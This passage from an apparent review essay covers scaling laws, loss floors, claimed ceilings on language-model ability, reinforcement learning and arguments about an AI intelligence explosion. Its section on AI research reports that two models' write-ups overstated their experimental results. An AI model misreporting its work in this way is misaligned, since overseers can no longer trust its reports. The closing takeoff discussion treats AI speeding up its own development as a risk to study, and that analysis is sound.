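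Other weaknesses of the design could make the measured gap too small or too large. If transformers owe their better exponent to long contexts, a limit of 128 tokens should favour the LSTM, and the real gap may be wider. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings could narrow the gap. Their projections to larger compute budgets are especially uncertain. They estimate that the innovations they studied had made training about 3,400 times as efficient by 2023. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, moves that estimate as low as 485 or as high as 36,000.

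I still trust the direction of the result, because Kaplan and colleagues had found the same with larger models. But the fits compare only the two designs' exponents, not their ceilings, because Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same floor from both designs' losses.

### Are the exponents fixed?

Few developers would now choose an LSTM for a large language model, so it matters more whether any change to a transformer can improve its exponent. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions.

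In June, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argued that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models, and that changes to the architecture or the data move only the coefficients. Their formula is

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀.

Here τ is training time weighted by step size, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and L₀ is the floor. The exponent of one third comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because each training step makes smaller corrections as the predictions become sharper. The width term arises because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another by an amount proportional to 1/m. The depth term arises because most layers do similar work and their errors partly cancel, as errors do when repeated measurements are averaged.

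The exponent for compute follows from these. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, its parameter count N increases with the cube of its width, so the width and depth terms both shrink as N^(−1/3). The data term shrinks as D^(−1/3), because training on new text makes the amount of data D roughly proportional to training time. The best use of a compute budget C is to increase N and D each as the square root of C, so the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6).

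Liu and Gore found that the formula fits three families of published models. When they let the time exponent vary for four models from one family, Pythia, the exponent ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. But all of these models are ordinary transformers, so the fits can't show what a different design would do. They present their idea as a hypothesis and acknowledge that other classes of network may have different exponents.

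Some evidence suggests that data matter more than this. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of points. They found scaling laws even when the data contained no power laws, which supports Liu and Gore's view that generic mechanisms can produce scaling laws. But when they replaced natural language with simpler and simpler imitations of it, the exponents shifted steadily. Outside language, *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, where building in a symmetry of the problem changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

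In September, Chen and colleagues reported that changing the transformer itself can raise its exponent. Their best design starts training with a middle block of layers that it applies twice. Between half and four fifths of the way through training, it copies the block, doubling the depth of the middle section, and then trains the copies separately. It also rescales the signal between blocks and adds back the output of the early layers.

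The exponent rose from 0.1095 to 0.1146 on one of the two text collections, and by a similar amount on the other. On the first, an ordinary transformer needed 1.6 times as much compute at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. Chen and colleagues project that this multiplier will reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, roughly the budget of a large modern training run. Because the gain in the exponent is so small, the multiplier would not reach 10 until about 10³⁸ operations at the same rate.

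The ordinary transformers in this comparison were trained with at most about 10²⁰ operations. At 1.2 × 10²¹, Chen and colleagues trained only the growing design, which ended up with 7.4 billion parameters, and compared it with a curve extrapolated from the ordinary transformers. Its loss was 0.03 lower than they had forecast, which favors the design but also shows that such forecasts can be off by that much. In one of their tests, using settings tuned for the ordinary transformer raised another variant's loss by only 0.008 at a small size, but eliminated its exponent gain. They tuned every design separately because an apparent difference in exponents can come from tuning.

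Some of the changes they tested affected only the coefficient. Giving each pass through the middle block its own weights, instead of reusing one set, saved 6% to 14% of the compute, depending on the variant, and the saving changed little with scale. So they agree with Liu and Gore that reusing layers does not by itself change the exponent.

The two papers may also be compatible on growth. Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay fixed only while the underlying mechanisms stay the same, and one of these mechanisms is that most layers do similar work. Chen and colleagues think their changes let the network make effective use of more layers. At 10²⁰ operations, the growing network's predictions kept changing noticeably until about the 36th layer, compared with the 24th in a similar network that didn't grow. That might count as a new mechanism. Alternatively, the exponents may be the same in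 the long run, and the curves may only look different over the hundredfold range of compute that Chen and colleagues measured. Training both designs at 10²² operations or more would help settle which explanation is right.

The Olmo Hybrid team combined attention with recurrence and found a better data coefficient but no clear difference in exponents or loss floors. None of these studies shows that one language model architecture has a lower loss floor than another.

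### What a floor measures

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced the version of the scaling law with a floor. They interpreted E as the entropy of text, meaning the randomness that remains for an ideal predictor. But the floor also includes the limits of the design, so

E = H + Δ,

where H is the entropy and Δ is the extra loss from patterns that the design never learns at any size. Only Δ can differ between two designs that see the same context. H also depends on the context, because a model that sees only the last 128 tokens has less to go on than one that sees 2,000.

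Even a real difference in Δ could be very hard to see. Suppose one token in every 100 names the cup that hides the ball at the end of a long shell game with five cups, and one design can't follow such games however large it grows. It has to guess, which adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to its loss on each of these tokens but raises its floor, averaged over all tokens, by only 0.016. Gundlach and colleagues list floors that different teams have fitted to web text, which range from 1.68 to 2.01. Two teams got 1.69 and 1.8 from the same training runs. With that much uncertainty, a model could fail every question of some kind and the effect on its floor could easily go undetected.

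Floors are hard to estimate because the curves approach them slowly. Chinchilla, the main model from Hoffmann and colleagues, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their fitted formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, which is 0.25 above their estimated floor of 1.69. Halving that gap would take about 90 times as much compute. Until someone trains a model much closer to the floor, a curve with a higher floor and a steeper exponent can look almost the same as one with a lower floor and a shallower exponent. The table compares two invented curves, 1.7 + C^(−0.15) and 1.5 + 1.2 × C^(−0.112), where C is compute in multiples of a starting amount.

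| Compute | Loss with a floor of 1.7 | Loss with a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 1 million | 1.83 | 1.76 |
| 1 billion | 1.74 | 1.62 |

Over the first thousandfold increase, the curves never differ by more than about 0.02, which is less than the error in Chen and colleagues' forecast. A researcher with data only from that range could not tell which floor was right. When Gundlach and colleagues let the floor vary, it came out close to 1.9 for both LSTMs and transformers. But their lowest losses were more than 2 above that value, so this is very weak evidence that the two designs share a floor.

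Artificial data would allow a better test because its entropy can be known exactly. In a random walk where every point has four equally likely neighbours, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats per step. If an architecture's loss levelled off at 1.45 however large the model grew and however well its developers trained it, the extra 0.06 would have to come from the architecture.

### Levelling off on a fixed supply of text

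Differences in where designs level off are easier to find when data are limited. Chen and colleagues trained models ten times over on the same 100 million tokens of text. Adding parameters helped at first, but then the models began to memorise the text and their loss on new text rose. When the networks instead looped through their middle layers more times, the loss fell further and began rising later. The best number of passes through those layers went from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest, where the looped network's loss was 0.11 lower than the same design's without loops.

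Part of the looped networks' advantage comes from tuning. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also reduces memorising, and larger networks need more of it. When Chen and colleagues tuned it for each model size, the networks without loops improved but still needed 2.2 times as much compute as looped ones to reach the same loss. Giving each pass its own weights removed the advantage, so it seems to come from having fewer parameters to memorise with. This difference appears when the amount of data is fixed, as it is for a child learning a language, and it may not persist when there is plenty of new text.

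### Floors in test scores

As a model grows, its loss can improve while its test scores get worse. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, enlarging ALBERT, a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer, lowered its loss from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on a reading test fell from 77 to 27. Some researchers therefore look for ceilings in test scores rather than in loss.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 open models that answer questions about images, with language networks of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted the error rate with a floor, a term for the size of the language network and a term for the number of tokens that represent the image. The average floor was 15.5% for reasoning questions and 7.3% for perception questions. They call a high floor a "cognitive ceiling".

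The average floors don't represent the typical fit, because the median floor was 0.1% for both kinds of question, the lowest value the fit allowed. Only five fits of each kind had floors of at least 20%, which was a third of the reasoning fits and a fifth of the perception fits. Each fit also used only four to six sizes of language network, and many of the exponents reached the limits the researchers had set.

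The results for single questions are more convincing. In about 31% of the pairings of a question with a series of models, the models were right less than a fifth of the time on average across all sizes and image resolutions. The share was 42% for reasoning questions and 27% for perception questions. From the smallest budget to the largest, the probability that the models gave to the right answer rose by only 1.4 percentage points on these questions, compared with 24 points on questions of medium difficulty. But models can be built with more than 72 billion parameters, and some questions may have wrong answer keys, which would lower any mind's score. Zhao and colleagues also compared only two families of models, so the small gains may reflect how those families were trained.

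A claimed ceiling on knowledge shows that such results can fail to generalise. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two older transformer families, OPT and Pythia, on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. The OPT models' accuracy stayed at 19% to 20% from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, although their loss on the answers fell by 31%. Accuracy on simple arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%.

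Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A model that always picked the same letter would score 20% if that letter was right for 50 of the 250 questions. The loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, but the models may not have been learning any mathematics. If Marín scored only the letter of the answer, giving the four letters equal probability would produce a loss of 1.39, which is lower than any of the models reached. The larger models may just have been getting better at recognising that the answer should be a letter.

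Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and warns that the pattern may not hold for other models. It had already failed to hold for Chinchilla, a transformer that also predicts one token at a time, which averaged 67.5% across all MMLU subjects in 2022. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, only a little over twice as many as the largest OPT model in Marín's tests, and Hoffmann and colleagues had trained it on about four times as much text as was usual for large models at the time.

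## Have AI systems run into the ceilings predicted for them?

Marín inferred a ceiling from a flat curve. Other critics have predicted ceilings from how language models work. These predictions are easier to test because each is based on a specific mechanism, and by late 2026 there was much evidence about them.

### Better than the players it learned from

Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, including its mistakes, so one might expect the model to be no better than the people who wrote the text.

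In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on records of games from Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another by players up to 1,300, and a third by players up to 1,500. The models were given the moves and result of each game, but not the board or the rules. The first two reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500. At that level, the first model would be expected to take about 93% of the points against players rated 1,000, the strongest it had learned from.

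The models managed this only when they played their most probable move nearly every time. For example, if players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and play each of six bad moves 10% of the time, a perfect imitator gives the best move a probability of 40%. It plays exactly as well as the players if it picks moves at random according to these probabilities, but it finds the best move every time if it always picks the most probable one. This works like a majority vote, in which the players' different mistakes cancel out.

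Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised imitator with unlimited data can't beat the best of its sources if it samples from their average, but sometimes can if it picks the most probable answer. Picking the most probable answer can also work when the sources are good at different things. If one chess player knows openings and another endgames, and each moves at random in the rest of the game, the right move still has the highest average probability in both phases.

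Voting can't remove mistakes that most players share. If 60% of players make the same mistake, the model will make it every time. The third model, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because those players' moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. They say they have shown only the removal of errors and have no evidence of novel reasoning. So a model that learns by imitation can somewhat surpass its sources, but this mechanism would not produce a proof that no mathematician had come close to.

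Predicting text can also require more skill than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each line contains a large number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the number to predict the rest of the line. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore take far more than human ability. The example doesn't show whether training can produce such skills, and training almost certainly can't teach a model to factor very large numbers.

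### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Chess programs surpassed people without relying on imitation. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind, began with random moves and learned only from the results of games against itself. Language model developers now use a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Because the model learns from its own attempts, human skill does not obviously limit how capable it can become.

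Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the base model, which is the network as pretraining leaves it, still limits what a model can do after reinforcement learning. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The models with reinforcement learning did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 percentage points more than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

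A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the first problem in 5% of attempts and the second in 1%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero, because it strengthens habits that don't work on the second problem. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model would never solve the second.

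Yue and colleagues read the base models' working on the hardest problems those models had solved and usually found at least one valid chain of reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They also found that the solutions the trained models wrote were already fairly probable under the base models.

But "the base model could already do it" means less as the number of attempts grows. Someone who picks legal chess moves at random will eventually play 40 perfect moves in a row, after something like 10⁵⁹ tries, and AlphaZero started out as that kind of player. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would also eventually find every answer, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts were enough, which is a practical number to run.

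Reinforcement learning gets stuck when correct answers are so rare that the model never produces one, because then there is nothing to reward. If a proof depends on ten difficult choices and the model gets each right one time in ten, it will find the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise the odds on each choice to one in two. The model would then find the proof about once in 1,000 attempts, often enough for training to reward it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a planned order of tasks, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) reported that much longer training let a small model solve some puzzles that its base model failed on every attempt.

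Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of early 2025. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. This suggests that the same network could hold skills that reinforcement learning had failed to give it, as with Bai and colleagues' multiplication network.

### One per cent per step

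LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they write one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but it sets a ceiling only if e can't fall. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model can finish at a given success rate. The evaluation organisation METR tracks a similar measure, the "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. When David Rein, a METR researcher, discussed the measure in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 50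 minutes. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons doubled about every seven months in METR's original estimate and about every three and a half months among recent models, which is roughly tenfold a year. In LeCun's terms, e has halved with each doubling.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they come in clusters, the same average error rate causes far fewer failures. A model that makes no errors in 95% of its tasks and 20 errors per 100 steps in the other 5% has an average error rate of 1%, yet it succeeds 95% of the time.

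METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 fit clustered errors better than independent ones. METR estimated that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take humans 27 minutes. If the risk of a fatal error were constant per minute, the model would succeed on about 9% of tasks that take nearly five hours, but METR's estimate is 50%. The comparison is imperfect, because a task's length in human time is not the number of steps the model takes, and some short tasks are simply difficult. Still, the estimates are hard to reconcile with a constant error rate.

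The assumption that errors stay uncorrected matters most. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and the model has a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing it. In the long run, the work contains an error about 5% of the time, however long the task is. A 1,000-step task then succeeds about 95% of the time instead of almost never. Only errors that the model can't repair accumulate as LeCun describes. If one error in a hundred can't be repaired, the success rate takes 10,000 steps to fall to 37%.

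Computer-checked mathematics is an extreme case of correction. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, so the agents could repair a mistake before building on it.

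LeCun could fairly answer that agents with proof checkers are no longer the bare language models he was criticising, but the same kind of network still generates the corrections, one token at a time.

Long tasks remain difficult where checking is harder. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The kind of work evidently matters a great deal, whereas success would depend mostly on task length if failure came mainly from the number of steps.

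### A plateau that ended

By late 2024, many people in the industry thought pretraining was nearing its limit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. Scaling laws were another reason for pessimism, since they predict that each tenfold increase in compute will bring a smaller improvement than the last.

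In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies use this measure to agree on shared safety standards. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

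Raschka takes the chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out how little difference there was between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached about 0.88. On this evidence, the people who said that pretraining had stalled for good were largely right about OpenAI for nearly three years, but the stall was temporary.

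In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate and less than 11 months at the new one. The data cover only 13 models, which is few for a fit with a break in it, so the factor of seven is much less certain than the fact that the decline sped up.

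Researchers disagree about the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved its problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the much older GPT-4.5, as one would expect if OpenAI spent the first months of 2026 catching up. gw doesn't claim to know that this account is true, only that any alternative should have to explain the facts better.

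Another possible explanation is that AI now speeds up the research. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. If gw's backlog explanation is right, the curve should soon flatten again as the backlog runs out. If AI is finding better training methods, the curve should stay steep or get steeper, at least until the loss nears its floor. The fitted floors are too uncertain to show how close that is.

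Some of the change could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the test exaggerates recent progress, because it consists of code and newer models train on more code. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that loss measured on code predicted the abilities of models with public weights about as well as loss measured on web pages or other text. This finding is somewhat reassuring, though it concerns other companies' models.

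Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This change would probably raise the measured loss rather than lower it. If the new tokens contain more text, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even when the model is no worse. With 5% more text per token, a loss of 0.90 would be equivalent to 0.86 on the old scale. The change may therefore account for part of the plateau, but it can't explain the steep fall two years later.

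Sutskever's worry about data also remains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public text collections and public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed for the same test scores by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They warn that large models may depend less on careful selection of text, and that better recipes also made much larger training runs possible. If good text ran out and synthetic text couldn't replace it, progress would lose the larger of these two sources. They have no particular reason to think this is happening, but they didn't test it.

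Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the Anthropic co-founder who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, shows loss falling over time at both companies. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods.

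### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a speed limit also matters for ceilings. Anthropic scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Faisal gives these figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
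| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their scores are 22 points apart. o3 also outscores GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, meaning it predicts text less well. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is measured on the base model, before that training, so it doesn't reflect those gains. It also doesn't capture the chain of thought that o1 and o3 rely on, because that doesn't improve the base model's predictions of the test text. And because the loss is averaged over all tokens, it can hide a large difference in ability when only a few tokens determine whether a program or proof works. Failing every long shell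 game, for example, would barely raise a model's loss.

Ivanov estimated how quickly capability scores rise at a fixed loss, meaning among models whose base models predict text equally well. Across 19 models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the rate was 6.9 points a year. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued if pretraining had not improved.

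Reinforcement learning may have given OpenAI and Anthropic a single boost each. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Progress at each company was roughly linear before and after the change. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, found a similar acceleration on three measures but none on a fourth, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. So abilities can improve even when the loss curve is flat, but progress may speed up on only some tasks.

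### Mathematics and research

Predicted ceilings have fallen most visibly in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the level saturated, so it can no longer be used to measure the models' limits.

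Open problems have no such limit. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks unsolved problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by brute search, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

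The majority vote that worked in chess can't explain this, because nobody in the training data had the right answer. Combining experts who know different things, the subject of Zhang and colleagues' second proof, might explain part of it. A model that has read nearly all of mathematics could bring together techniques that no single person knew. But the model still has to search for the right combination, which reinforcement learning has trained models to do. It is unclear how often the base models would have found the same proofs in 1,000 attempts, so these results don't settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues. They do refute the claim that learning from human text keeps a system at or below the level of the people who wrote it.

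The models still fail at most of what they try. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave one of them about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published solutions to or progress on 372 (about 9%).

Results are weaker in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Their agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions,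 but the researchers who had first worked on those questions rejected both results.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two fields. A model can check a step in a formal proof in seconds and at almost no cost, and developers can use the same checks as rewards in training. An experiment on a training method takes hours or days, costs money and produces noisy results, and a method that helps a small network may not help a large one. But people face these obstacles too, and they did find the method in Epoch AI's test.

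### Reading an unbroken record

A claim that AI systems can't pass a certain level is refuted as soon as one does, and several claims about language models have failed this way. An unbroken rise is much weaker evidence against a higher ceiling. If time horizons were growing along an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a limit 20 times the current level, growth would be only 5% slower than with no limit. The doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of 3.5, a difference far too small to notice in METR's data.

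The programs that proved theorems in 2026 combined neural networks, pretraining, reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and often a proof checker. Each addition may have removed a ceiling that limited systems without it. LeCun may therefore be right about the limits of a model that can't check its work, and Yue and colleagues may be right about the limits of the reinforcement learning of early 2025.

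OpenAI's loss curve was flat for most of 2023 to 2025, as one would expect at a ceiling, and then fell faster than before, so a plateau alone doesn't establish a ceiling. Better evidence would be a task on which several developers made no progress despite more compute, different training methods and better data, while people or some other kind of mind still did it well. Inventing training methods met the last condition in October 2026, when people were still better at it than AI systems. But a few low scores from a single month aren't enough to show a lack of progress, and the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 had been only about 5% 15 months earlier.

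## What do ceilings imply for the speed of an AI takeoff?

Inventing training methods may be the most important task at which people still beat AI systems, because a system that did it well could help build a better successor. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdid people at every intellectual activity. Because those activities include designing machines, it could design better ones, and Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

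Any ceiling would end an explosion eventually. Some critics go further and argue that limits would keep one from starting.

### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet argued against Good in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). One of his arguments starts from the no-free-lunch theorems. If no method is best at every problem, he reasons, intelligence exists only relative to particular problems, and nobody can raise it in general. A forum reply, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the familiar objection that the theorems matter only in a world without patterns. A simpler objection is that Good's argument needs a machine that is good at designing AI, and a narrow specialist might be enough for that.

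Chollet's other main argument is that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that our surroundings, not our brains, now limit our intelligence. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. Chollet points out that few people with very high IQs make great discoveries.

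Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the environment, and Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human as seen by a chimpanzee. The comparison is fair, because chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to talk as children do. Some differences between brains therefore matter a great deal even in the same surroundings. Differences between humans are much smaller, so we can infer little about larger differences from Chollet's evidence about IQ.

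Chollet's best evidence is the history of science. Scientists use what they discover to build better instruments and discover more, so science already improves itself. Yet he says it advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists and their budgets have grown exponentially. He expects AI to run into the same bottlenecks and diminishing returns. This assumes that AI research done by AI would progress like science done by people. One large difference is that better AI software can produce both better researchers and more of them on the same chips. Scientific discoveries have hardly changed scientists' brains, and societies can't double the number of scientists in a few months.

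### Eighteen times as many researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad develops the point about diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues against the strong hypothesis that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. His five reasons for doubt include physical limits, the risk that one slow step will hold up all the others, and the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find. As evidence for the last, he cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

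That rise, though steep, may not be steep enough to support his conclusion. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort yielded almost five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had done the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are stronger than this feedback.

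However, doubling the number of transistors may not double the amount of research. Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the hardware behind it, as when exponential growth in computing power produces only steady gains in chess ratings. How slow this growth looks depends on the scale. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points. The rating then rises linearly with the number of doublings, but the odds of winning against a fixed opponent rise exponentially, multiplying by about 1.4 with each doubling, because a 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. Neither scale measures how much a better system adds to AI research, which is what matters here.

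*Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against such criticisms, but describes it more modestly than Thorstad does, as a period of rapid technological progress after AI starts contributing to AI research. Diminishing returns could rule out Thorstad's version and still allow this one.

### Power divided by resistance

Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who both take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, also centre their arguments on returns. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) identifies the main unknown as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", in which a mind uses its thinking to develop larger brains, faster brains or better designs, and these produce more thinking to reinvest. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of the same size, there will be ten in total, including the first, and then the process stops. If each leads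 to 1.1, the process continues until something changes the returns.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence about returns in the growth of human ancestors' brains, in Moore's law and in the history of chess programs. Natural selection roughly tripled the size of our ancestors' brains over a few million years, and he sees no sign that each addition was worth less than the one before. That is suggestive, but natural selection favoured brains that helped primates survive and reproduce, and those returns may differ from the returns on AI research. Yudkowsky recognised that such evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which observations would refute it.

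Bostrom summarised the issue in a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it offsets the extra effort, and ability grows by the same amount each year. Near a ceiling, recalcitrance rises without limit and growth stops.

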